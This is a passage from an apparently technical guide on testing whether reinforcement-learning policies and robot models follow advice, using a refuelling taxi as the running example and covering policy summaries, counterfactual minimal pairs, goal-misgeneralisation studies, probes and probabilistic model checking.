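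The ranking needs changing because it measures reward, not whether the policy follows the advice. Ten steps after a disagreement about refuelling, both taxis may still be in good positions. If the two policies' ratings add up to 1.62 for one taxi's position and 1.64 for the other's, the disagreement scores 0.02, and a disagreement over a wrong turn could easily displace it from the summary. A tester could instead rank disagreements by the difference between the two taxis' lowest fuel levels with a passenger aboard.

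It also helps to run the algorithm on two unadvised taxis trained from different seeds, since they will disagree too. If an advised and an unadvised taxi choose differently in 30% of trigger cases, and two unadvised taxis do so in 25%, most of the first pair's disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs. The tester should also count how often the advised taxi is the one that refuels.

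### Showing which reward tips a decision

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) points out that clips show what a policy does but not what information it used to choose its actions. A taxi that turns towards the pump might be responding to its fuel level, or just to the number of steps since its last stop. The paper combined clips with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that influenced an action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maps contributed little and that people found them hard to interpret.

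Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate action value for each component of its reward and chooses the action with the highest total. If the advice entered the taxi's training as a shaping reward, it can be one of the components:

| Action | Value from the task | Value from the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up now | 0.93 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
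| Refuel first | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The task values alone favour picking up, so the advice changes the decision here. This is useful evidence that the choice is due to the advice, but a comparison policy is still needed. The taxi learned its task values while the advice was already affecting its driving, and a taxi trained without the advice might value these actions differently. The method also fails for potential-based shaping, where the advice column would eventually show the same number for every action.

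Participants in two experiments, 127 with a driving game and 159 with Pac-Man, had to work out what each agent prioritised most. Some saw important states and others saw a random sample of states, and half of each group also saw the decomposed values. The decomposed values improved people's answers in both games. Showing people important states rather than random ones helped on its own only in Pac-Man, and it had no significant overall benefit for people who also saw the decomposed values.

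Having both kinds of help may be useful when preferences are close. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the decomposed values for randomly sampled states. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Septon and colleagues also found that people who saw the decomposed values did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but were no more satisfied or confident. An owner's opinion of a summary is therefore a poor guide to how much they have learned from it.

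### Summaries written by a language model

All of these methods leave the owner to find the pattern in the policy's behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find it instead. Its method, SySLLM, runs the agent and uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into English captions. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a summary from the captions and a description of the environment. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, SySLLM doesn't need action values, so it could also work for policies that don't have them.

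They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, lava and moving obstacles, using captions from 50 episodes per agent. To avoid an unusual summary, they generated ten, converted each to a vector representing its meaning, and kept the one that was fifth closest to the average, because summaries near the average tend to be vague and those far from it dwell on details of particular episodes. For Crafter, a more complicated game similar to Minecraft, they used five episodes per agent, summarised each episode separately, and then combined the summaries.

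The experts were graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Three of them watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. Recall is the share of the experts' points that appeared in SySLLM's summary, with a partial match counting as half. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted, with partial acceptance also counting as half.

| Agents | Recall | Precision |
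|---|---|---|
| Six MiniGrid agents | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| All eight, including two Crafter agents | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Recall ranged from 0.687 for an agent that unlocked doors efficiently to 0.931 for the trained Crafter agent. These scores measure agreement with people who had seen two minutes of video, rather than accuracy. The precision score may also be too high, because the experts judged many of the points only after reading them in SySLLM's summary, and it is easier to agree with a plausible statement than to come up with it. The experts agreed with each other about 70% of the time.

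Admoni and colleagues also recruited 200 members of the public and kept 192 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too fast. The participants watched two minutes of an agent, then compared SySLLM's text with a HIGHLIGHTS video. The text got higher ratings on every measure, and 75.5% preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, text summaries gave no significant advantage over video summaries on any of the three questions, though participants did better than guessing with both. On the question about an agent that could see only nearby squares, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. An owner might likewise prefer a written account of the taxi, and trust it more,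 without being any better at recognising a taxi that follows the fuel rule.

### Teams of agents

Advice to a team often concerns who does what and in which order, and summarising each agent separately can misrepresent this. Suppose two taxis share a pump and their owner advises that one should stay on the road while the other refuels. In 40% of runs only the first taxi begins by refuelling, in 40% only the second does, and in 20% both do. Each taxi therefore begins by refuelling in 60% of runs, so a summary of each taxi's most common behaviour would show both at the pump. This would suggest that the taxis usually ignore the advice, when they do so in only 20% of runs.

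Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a team's behaviour in one diagram. Each agent acts on what it can see locally, and there is no shared clock. Their algorithm reads the tasks that each agent completed, in order, and draws one node per task, labelled with every agent that took part. An arrow from one task to another means that the team finished the first task before the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The algorithm then removes any arrow that the others make redundant.

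In a 20-person study, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these diagrams, compared with 3.1 with side-by-side graphs of each agent. The questions covered who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. An adviser would want to know similar things.

The diagrams are also much smaller. For nine agents in a search-and-rescue task, a diagram had 8 nodes, while the side-by-side graphs had 534. But each diagram covers one episode, while the graphs covered 100, and in this task all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. The participants therefore saw the three most frequent plans with their probabilities. For advice about order, it would be better to have a program check every diagram and count the episodes in which the order was right, wrong or unknown.

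Boggess and colleagues' method can also answer questions such as "When do these agents do this task?", and it marks a condition with "may" if the order of events is uncertain. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions it extracted were uncertain. Marking them this way avoids overclaiming, but such answers wouldn't help an adviser much.

### Missing cases and invented patterns

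A summary drawn from ordinary runs can leave out the advice just because the occasion for it never arose. If 3% of the taxi's runs contain a trigger case, there is more than a one-in-five chance that 50 runs contain none, since 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. The remedy is to start extra runs in trigger cases and take a fixed number of examples at each fuel level. Some should begin with a third job, which never came up in training. (Constructing situations that differ further from training is a method in its own right, and the next section covers it.)

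Language models can also describe patterns that aren't there. One of Admoni and colleagues' agents could see every square in front of it, however far away, but according to the summary it had a limited range of vision and had to move closer to distant objects to detect them. The summary also gave the number of episodes as 70 instead of 50, perhaps because the prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps. In Crafter, the summary of an agent that chose its actions at random described its behaviour as "predictable", and the experts still gave that summary the highest precision of all, 0.929.

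Some readers especially liked the text because it seemed to explain why the agent acted as it did. The model had only captions of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess. A tester should require the model to cite episodes and steps for every pattern it reports, then have a program count how often each pattern holds. For the claim that the taxi "usually refuels before picking up", the program can check every pick-up in the logs. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each claim as evidence, but clips that fit a claim are easy to find, so the tester should also look for exceptions.

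The mistake about vision probably came from the prompt, which included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a hint that it might see only part of the grid. Quoting the fuel rule in the prompt could similarly lead the model to treat every stop at the pump as obedience, so the model that writes the summary shouldn't see the advice. To make sure the summary covers fuel, the tester can give the model a neutral list of topics, such as routes, pick-ups, refuelling and waiting. The logs need cleaning too. SySLLM's logs include the cumulative reward at each step, which would reveal which taxis had received advice if it contained a shaping reward. If the advice is part of the policy's input, the captions must omit it.

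People have the same weakness, and an owner who expects a careful taxi will probably see one. The ten taxis from the earlier comparison, five advised and five not, allow a blind test. The tester collects the same number of trigger cases from each taxi, has the model summarise each one without knowing the rule, and removes the names. The owner, who knows the rule, then sorts the summaries into five advised and five unadvised. There are 252 ways to do this, so guessing has a 0.4% chance of producing a perfect sort. If the owner misplaces one taxi from each group, the evidence is weak, because guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time (26 in 252). A perfect sort would show that the advice changed the taxis' driving in a way the owner can recognise, although the advised taxis might still break the rule quite often.

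## Changing the situation or the instruction and watching the response

A taxi may turn towards a fuel pump because its tank is low, because it has just finished a job, or because the pump is on the way. A tester can find out which by changing one condition, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the taxi still turns. This method, called counterfactual probing, works on a policy that has already finished training. It is the most direct test of generality because the tester can also create situations that never occur in ordinary runs.

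### Building minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two test situations that differ only in the feature the advice refers to. For the fuel rule, the taxi could be beside a waiting passenger whose ride takes 4 units of fuel. The tank holds 5 units in one version and 9 in the other, so the taxi would arrive with 1 unit or 5. The grid, the pump, the number of finished jobs and the random seed are the same in both. Under the rule, the taxi should refuel before the ride if the tank holds 5 units, but not if it holds 9.

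Running only the low-tank version measures conformance. The high-tank version removes the trigger, so a taxi that still goes to the pump must be refuelling for some other reason. The tester can then bring the two fuel levels closer together to find where the behaviour changes. Under the owner's rule, the behaviour should change between 7 units, where the taxi would arrive with 3, and 8, where it would arrive with 4. If the behaviour changes between 5 and 6, the taxi has learned a fuel rule, but with a threshold of 2.

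The tester also has to separate the trigger from cues that accompanied it in training. Suppose the tank was nearly always low just after the first job and nearly full before it. A taxi could then do well by refuelling after the first job, whatever the gauge shows. Two unusual starting states separate this habit from the fuel rule:

| | 5 units in the tank | 9 units in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| No job finished | The rule requires refuelling, the habit doesn't | Neither requires refuelling |
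| One job finished | Both require refuelling | The habit requires refuelling, the rule doesn't |

Training consisted mostly of the two kinds of cases where the rule and the habit agree, so a tester who samples from the training data will rarely see them disagree.

In the hardest test, the taxi has to break a habit to follow the advice. If its usual route passes the pump, the tester can move the pump three squares away, so that the taxi has to leave the route to refuel. A taxi that still refuels there is very unlikely to be doing so by accident. But a taxi that doesn't refuel may be going against the advice because the detour would lose it a job, so the tester should record that loss as well.

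### Measuring the effect

The effect of the trigger is the change in the probability of the advised action:

effect = P(advised action | trigger present) − P(advised action | trigger absent).

An effect of 1 means the policy takes the advised action whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. An effect of 0 means the trigger makes no difference, and a negative effect means the trigger makes the policy less likely to take the advised action. Here the advised action is "refuel before picking up", which takes several moves, so the tester estimates each probability by running the taxi many times from the same state. If the taxi and the simulator are both deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1, and the tester has to average over many pairs.

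Suppose the tester tries three positions for the pump and also tests a comparison taxi that never received the advice:

| Position of the pump | Refuels with 5 units | Refuels with 9 units | Effect | Effect for the unadvised taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the usual route | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One square off the route | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Three squares off the route | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

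Conformance is highest in the top row, where the effect is smallest, because the taxi stops at that pump almost regardless of its fuel. The average effect is 0.35 for the advised taxi and 0.20 for the unadvised one. Even the unadvised taxi refuels more often when its tank is low, because running out ends the run. Only the difference of 0.15 is evidence that the advice mattered, and the owner would need several training runs of each taxi to rule out chance. The averages also don't show that the advised taxi breaks the rule more often than it keeps it in the bottom row.

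### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn to pursue a cue that always accompanied the reward in training, instead of the thing that earns the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

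This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what earned the reward in training. The agents still jumped and dodged competently. The reward was also correct, since it was always given for reaching the coin, but going right had earned exactly the same reward in training. These agents had received no advice, but a taxi agent could make the same mistake if the trigger for the fuel rule always coincided in training with something easier to learn.

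An agent that just runs right will hit some coins by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues also measured how many coins an agent would collect if it couldn't see them. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59.13% could pass for partial success.

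More varied training can fix the problem, though the amount of variation needed differs. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region. A developer who has added some variation still has to test whether it was enough.

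Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't seeking it. They might instead have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how good a state is, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic's values therefore suggested a different goal from the agent's actions, which is a problem for summary methods such as HIGHLIGHTS that use those values to choose clips.

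An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. The agent trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. A taxi trained where fuel was scarce might likewise stop at every pump, and only tests with a full tank would reveal this.

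An agent's choice of cue is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in successive stages, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

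Despite this, each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So a moderate number of minimal pairs may reveal a lot about the others, at least in a world this simple. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A taxi that receives the fuel rule late in training could keep an older habit, so the tester should include some situations from its earlier tasks.

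### Reversing what went together in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a similar reversal to distinguish learning a rule from learning surface statistics. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of arbitrary tokens. For example, "fig oak fig" follows the pattern ABA, and "fig oak oak" follows ABB. After seeing one example and two new tokens, the model must complete the new sequence in the same pattern.

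Li and Webb then made a shortcut available. In the most extreme version, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could therefore solve the task by memorising which group each token belonged to, without comparing the tokens in the example. All the models still scored near the maximum on new sequences of the same kind.

At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two groups. The swap should not affect a model that had learned the pattern, but it should cause wrong answers from one that had memorised the groups. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed this test, while models with a much larger vocabulary passed, even though they too could have memorised the groups. An ordinary test could not have distinguished the two kinds of model. These were small networks trained from scratch on one narrow task, so the result is stronger evidence that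 the test works than it is evidence about how large language models learn.

### Robots asked for a different object

When a policy reads instructions as it runs, the tester can change the words and keep the situation fixed. Jiang and colleagues did this in the study where four robot policies kept going for the usual object. Two of them, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia, turn images and words directly into actions. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learned to predict how the scene would change.

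Each of the ten simulated scenes contained six grocery items, and a typical instruction was "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues replaced the item named in the instruction with each of the other five in turn, all of which also appeared in the training data. They repeated the test with two of the policies on physical robots in six scenes. The table gives percentages of trials.

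| Policy | Went for the named object | Completed the new task | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
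| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Given a new instruction, the policies usually did the task they had learned in that scene during training, and did it well, so clumsiness doesn't explain these results. Confusion doesn't explain them either, because it would have led to attempts spread over several objects or to nothing useful. This is goal misgeneralisation again, with the scene as the cue. Learning to predict how the scene would change didn't help, since FastWAM, which learned to do this, went for the named object least often.

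It would be natural to conclude that these policies ignore language, but a second test rules that out. Jiang and colleagues replaced either the object names with random nouns or the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp beside a volcano. They then measured how often the policies completed the original task. A policy that ignored words would have scored the same every time. These are the percentages for two of the sets of simulated tasks, called Object and Goal:

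| Tasks and instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, original | 98.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Object, random nouns | 96.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| Object, random sentence | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Goal, original | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Goal, random nouns | 81.5 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 61.4 |
| Goal, random sentence | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

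The two sets of tasks differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out that the Goal tasks all share one scene, so the robot has to use the words to tell them apart. All four policies nearly always failed these tasks when given a random sentence. In the Object tasks, the scene alone identifies the usual target, and the policies often succeeded with a meaningless instruction. This fits the argument in *APT* that a policy gains little from reading an instruction it could have guessed from the scene.

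Random sentences also lowered success on the Object tasks, by 13 to 50 percentage points. This shows that the words affect the policies, but not that the policies had been following their meaning. A sentence may disturb a robot's movements just because it is unfamiliar, so a tester who tried only corrupted instructions could easily mistake the drop in success for evidence that the policies follow instructions.

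### Information that doesn't control the action

Jiang and colleagues then looked inside the networks to see what had happened to the new instruction. They first worked out which action each layer represented and how much that action changed with the instruction. Random sentences generally changed it most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an object that wasn't there. This comparison used one successful run per policy and measured only the size of the change, so a large change didn't necessarily mean that the robot's hand moved closer to the named object.

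They next used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes identified the currently named object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on the robot tasks. So the new object's name was still in the network, even though the robot reached for the old object.

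This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes read activity averaged over the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. Recovering "milk" from a network's representation of "pick up the milk" shows that the network encoded the word, but it is little evidence that the network connected the word to the carton on the table. A more demanding test would probe the part of the network that produces the actions.

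The researchers also estimated how much the instruction contributed to the actions through attention, which lets one part of a transformer draw information from another. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on the main set of simulated tasks, about 1.7% on a set of two-armed tasks and 9.7% on the physical robot. For GR00T N1.7, the shares in the same order were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%. Images or the robot's own position contributed more. But an instruction usually takes up dozens of tokens and the images take up hundreds or thousands, so a quarter of the total isn't obviously a small share.

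In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. The attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce both times. They also found that fine-tuning had made the network's representation of the instructions vary more with the scene and less with the named object. Both findings fit the behaviour, but they don't claim that either causes it, and a single attention map is weak evidence.

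Together, the tests distinguish three properties. A policy is sensitive to words if changing them changes its behaviour. Information is decodable if a classifier can read it from the network. A policy is obedient if changing the words moves its behaviour towards what the new words specify, and only obedience is evidence that the policy follows advice. On the Object tasks, π0.5 was sensitive to the instruction and the named object was decodable, yet the robot went for that object in only 13.0% of trials.

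### When words do control the robot

Fang and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same failure. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives policies new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the object named in the new instruction in 30.8% of trials and the one from the original task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, an older policy, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the ordinary training tasks, and π0.5 completed 51.7%.

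Fang and colleagues also removed the habitual object from some scenes but kept the new instructions. Averaged over three policies, this raised the rate of touching the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies must therefore have had some ability to follow these instructions, but the presence of the habitual object interfered with it. A tester can make the same edit to tell whether another policy can't follow the advice or has a habit that competes with it.

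They also tried a remedy that works while the robot runs. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words).

When ω is greater than 1, the words influence the action more than they normally would. When a separately trained policy supplied the action without words, π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of trials, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

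Changing the object named in the instruction can't show whether the robot is reaching for the old object or for the place where it usually stands, but moving the objects can. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tried both changes on a version of π0.5 that puts fruit on a plate. When they changed the named fruit, the robot reached for the old one in all 10 trials. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, the robot picked up the correct fruit in only 3 of 18 trials and otherwise reached for the old location, so it had mostly memorised a place. It may have reached for the right fruit slightly more often than that, because failed grasps also counted as failures.

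By contrast, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, found that π0.5 could follow a changed instruction quite well. They trained it on scenes with several plausible objects, where only the instruction identified the right one, and tested it on objects it hadn't seen. It reached the named object in 74% of trials with the normal instruction and 72% when they named another object in the same scene. The tasks and measures differ from those in the other studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the better result is most likely because π0.5 had to use the instruction during training to identify the right object.

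Even this policy reached for some object in 99% to 100% of trials when Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction, asked for an unspecified "object", or named something that wasn't there. The instruction determined which object the robot chose, but not whether it reached for one at all. Advice is often about whether to act, so a taxi might reliably collect whichever passenger the owner names and still do so when its tank is nearly empty.

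Ordinary robot data can also be edited so that a policy has to use the instructions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to suggest other instructions the robot could have followed at points in its recorded runs. A simpler policy then supplied short sequences of actions to match. The edited data paired the same scene with different actions under different instructions, so a policy that ignored the instructions could no longer fit it. In terms of the inequality from *APT*, this increases how much the instructions can reduce the training loss.

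The extra data roughly doubled success on real tasks, including picking up objects among distractors. Without distractors, policies trained with and without it did about equally well, so a test on uncluttered scenes would not have shown the benefit. The method also tolerates mistakes in the new instructions, since human judges considered only about 70% of them accurate.

### Advice that leaves no text to swap

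All of these robots read an instruction while they act. If the advice was present only during training, as with a shaping reward or a model trained on revised answers, the finished policy has no instruction to edit, so the tester has to change the situation instead. For the taxi, the tester can change the fuel, the passenger or the pump. For a language model trained not to use emojis in emails to the boss, the tester can change the recipient in the user's request from the boss to a friend and keep everything else the same. Held-out audits of models trained on written principles use a similar idea on a larger scale.

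Even when a policy takes text as input, swapping the text shows only whether the policy follows the current sentence. If a taxi policy changes its fuel threshold as soon as the sentence says "7 units" instead of "4 units", the tester still has to remove the sentence and run the policy in edited situations to see whether it has absorbed a fuel rule.

Unlike advice, an instruction such as "pick up the milk" also specifies the task, so a robot that ignores it fails. A taxi that ignores the fuel rule may still finish every job, which makes ignored advice harder to notice. The swap studies therefore probably make the problem look easier to detect than it usually is.

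### Edits that mislead

Some edits create states that can never occur. The taxi burns fuel on every move away from the pump, so it can never be in the far corner of the grid with a full tank. Training did not constrain what the taxi does there, so a wrong turn in that state is weak evidence of how it will drive for a customer. The simplest fix is to edit only the start of a run, such as the starting fuel or the position of the pump, and let the taxi reach the test state by its own moves.

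An impossible state can still be informative if the policy remains competent in it. The agent could never pass through the end wall in the normal CoinRun game, but when the test made the wall passable, the agent ran through it so consistently that the result is hard to dismiss. If the agent had jumped at random, the test would have shown only that a strange wall confused it.

Langosco and colleagues describe this difference mathematically. They compare how likely the agent's path would be under a mixture of agents pursuing various goals with how likely it would be under a mixture of arbitrary policies that pursue none. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for an agent that headed straight for the wrong place and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, but a tester can use a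 rougher check. If the taxi still drives efficiently and completes jobs in the edited situation, its failure to refuel is probably not a general breakdown.

Another problem is that an edit can change several things at once. Moving the pump changes the length of the route, the cost of refuelling and perhaps which places the taxi can reach. If the taxi stops refuelling, any of these could be the reason. The tester can move the pump when the tank is full, so that the rule doesn't require refuelling, and see how much the driving changes anyway. When Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object, they also left the robot with fewer objects to choose from, which alone could make it touch the right one more often. Replacing the habitual object with an unfamiliar one would have kept the number the same.

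Edits to text need the same care, because a new word may be rarer or longer than the one it replaces. Li and Webb built their test prompts for the two patterns from the same tokens in different orders, so differences in vocabulary couldn't explain the result. For the emoji rule, a tester could put "boss" and "friend" into the same sentences, and use many such pairs so that the oddities of individual sentences tend to cancel out.

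The opposite mistake is to use test cases too similar to those in training. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, but an agent that ignores the coin can pass thousands of unseen levels because the coin is always at the right-hand end. The number of test cases matters less here than what varies between them. The tester should list everything that stayed constant or changed together in training, then vary each item separately. For the taxi, these include the position of the pump, the size of the tank, the number of jobs and the order in which fuel ran low. The tester should keep the results for each item separate, because a taxi may cope with a new pump position and still fail on a third job.

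Training on edited situations can also make the tests less informative. If developers use CAST or a similar method, a test that swaps the named object resembles the training data. A policy may pass that test but fail when the scene itself changes, so the tester should keep some kinds of edit out of training.

### Controls for claims about internal activity

Internal measurements need controls of their own, because a linear probe finds any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns the policy never uses. One control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it does almost as well, it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, and its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the policy.

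Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes to read how much of a task π0.5 still had to do. The probes, including larger, non-linear ones, did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, so the information was there. A linear probe explained 95% of its variation (an R² of 0.95). But when they changed the fruit in the instruction, so that the robot was no longer making progress on the task it had been given, the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently been estimating progress from the images alone. A new probe trained on examples with swapped instructions did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33.

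A control with shuffled labels would not have revealed that the first probe ignored language. The tester also has to change the input and check whether the probe's output changes correctly. A probe that predicts the taxi will refuel soon might be using the number of finished jobs. If its output stays the same when only the fuel level changes, it isn't evidence that the taxi's policy represents the fuel rule.

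Even a probe that passes both tests shows only that information is available. To find out whether the policy uses it, the tester has to change the internal activity and watch the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues altered π0.5's activity to make the task look further along by a fifth. The change had no visible effect on readings in later layers, and the robot did not start acting as if it were at a later stage. They tried only one direction of change, at one layer and one strength, so π0.5 may still use progress in a form they missed.

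Li and Webb's intervention was more successful. They took 1,000 prompts for each of their two patterns and averaged the network's activity at the token that reveals the pattern. The difference between the two averages should represent the pattern. They then added this difference to the activity at every layer for new prompts and measured how often the model gave the answer that the other pattern required, which they call the flip rate.

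The flip rate was 98% when any token could be A or B in training, and near zero when every token had a fixed role, although accuracy on ordinary test sequences was near the maximum in both cases. More varied training generally raised the flip rate. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% for models trained on two patterns and 95% for models trained on ten. In some models with small vocabularies, the flip rate started low and became much higher after long further training, so the result of an intervention on one checkpoint may not hold for the finished model.

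A tester could try the same thing on the taxi by subtracting its network's average activity with 9 units of fuel from its average activity with 5, then adding the difference to the activity in a state with 9 units. If the taxi relies on the gauge, it should then go to the pump. Adding random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance has that effect. An unadvised taxi may rely on its gauge too, so the tester should run the intervention on both. If it works much more often on the advised taxis across several training runs, that would suggest the advice made fuel matter more to the decision. If it works on neither, the minimal pairs are still the better evidence, because they measure what the taxi does without assuming how its network stores the fuel level.

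## Model checking and other formal checks

Edited situations show what a policy does only in the cases a tester thought to try. Model checking can cover every situation the policy could reach from a given start, but it requires an exact mathematical model of the environment. Given that model, software computes the probability that the policy satisfies a formula, rather than estimating it from a sample of runs.

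### From a policy to a Markov chain

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability Tr(s, a)(s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The MDP leaves the choice of action open until the tester fixes a policy π. The taxi then always takes action π(s) in state s, so the next state is s′ with probability Tr(s, π(s))(s′). The result is a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state.

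Suppose a passenger is waiting and the taxi has 5 units of fuel. The MDP has a branch for every action the taxi could take. If the policy sends the taxi to the pump, the chain keeps only that branch and drops everything that could happen only after an immediate pick-up.

COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues describe in *COOL-MC* (2022), builds this chain one state at a time. The tester writes the environment in the modelling language PRISM, where each command has a condition, an action and the changes that follow. For example, a command could let the taxi drive north if it has fuel and isn't at the top edge, and then lower its fuel by 1. COOL-MC begins at the starting state, obtains the network's action there, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It then passes the chain to Storm, a program that computes probabilities.

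The chain can be much smaller than the MDP. For a taxi policy that Gross and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, the MDP had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. COOL-MC also works with any network architecture, because it needs only the network's action in each state.

### Computing a probability

Testers usually write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts a probability bound in front of a formula about a run. These are some examples for the taxi:

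| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≥0.95(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2) | With probability at least 0.95, the taxi finishes both jobs and keeps the fuel rule until then |
| P≤0.01(◇ fuel = 0) | The probability of ever running out of fuel is at most 0.01 |
| P≤0.01(◇≤20 fuel = 0) | The probability of running out within 20 steps is at most 0.01 |
| P=?(◇ jobs_done = 3) | A request for the probability of ever finishing a third job |

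A small chain shows how the computation works. From the start, the taxi moves on safely with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the fuel rule. From the next state, it finishes its jobs with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns to the start. Let x be the probability that a taxi at the start eventually finishes without breaking the rule, and y the same probability from the next state. Then

x = 0.9y and y = 0.8 + 0.2x,

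so x = 0.9(0.8 + 0.2x) = 0.72 + 0.18x, which gives x = 0.72/0.82 ≈ 0.878.

The taxi therefore fails a requirement of 0.95. To pass, it would have to move on safely from the start with probability of about 0.96. The equation also accounts for runs that return to the start any number of times. A tester who simulated 1,000 runs would get an estimate with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and would still not know whether the sample had missed some rare loop.

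Storm solves the same kind of equations with one unknown per state, usually by improving an approximation until the error is within a set tolerance, so the choice of tolerance affects the answer. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) compute the best possible chance of winning a children's board game called Orchard. Storm returned 0.631 with its default tolerance of one in a million, but 0.582 with a tolerance of 0.1.

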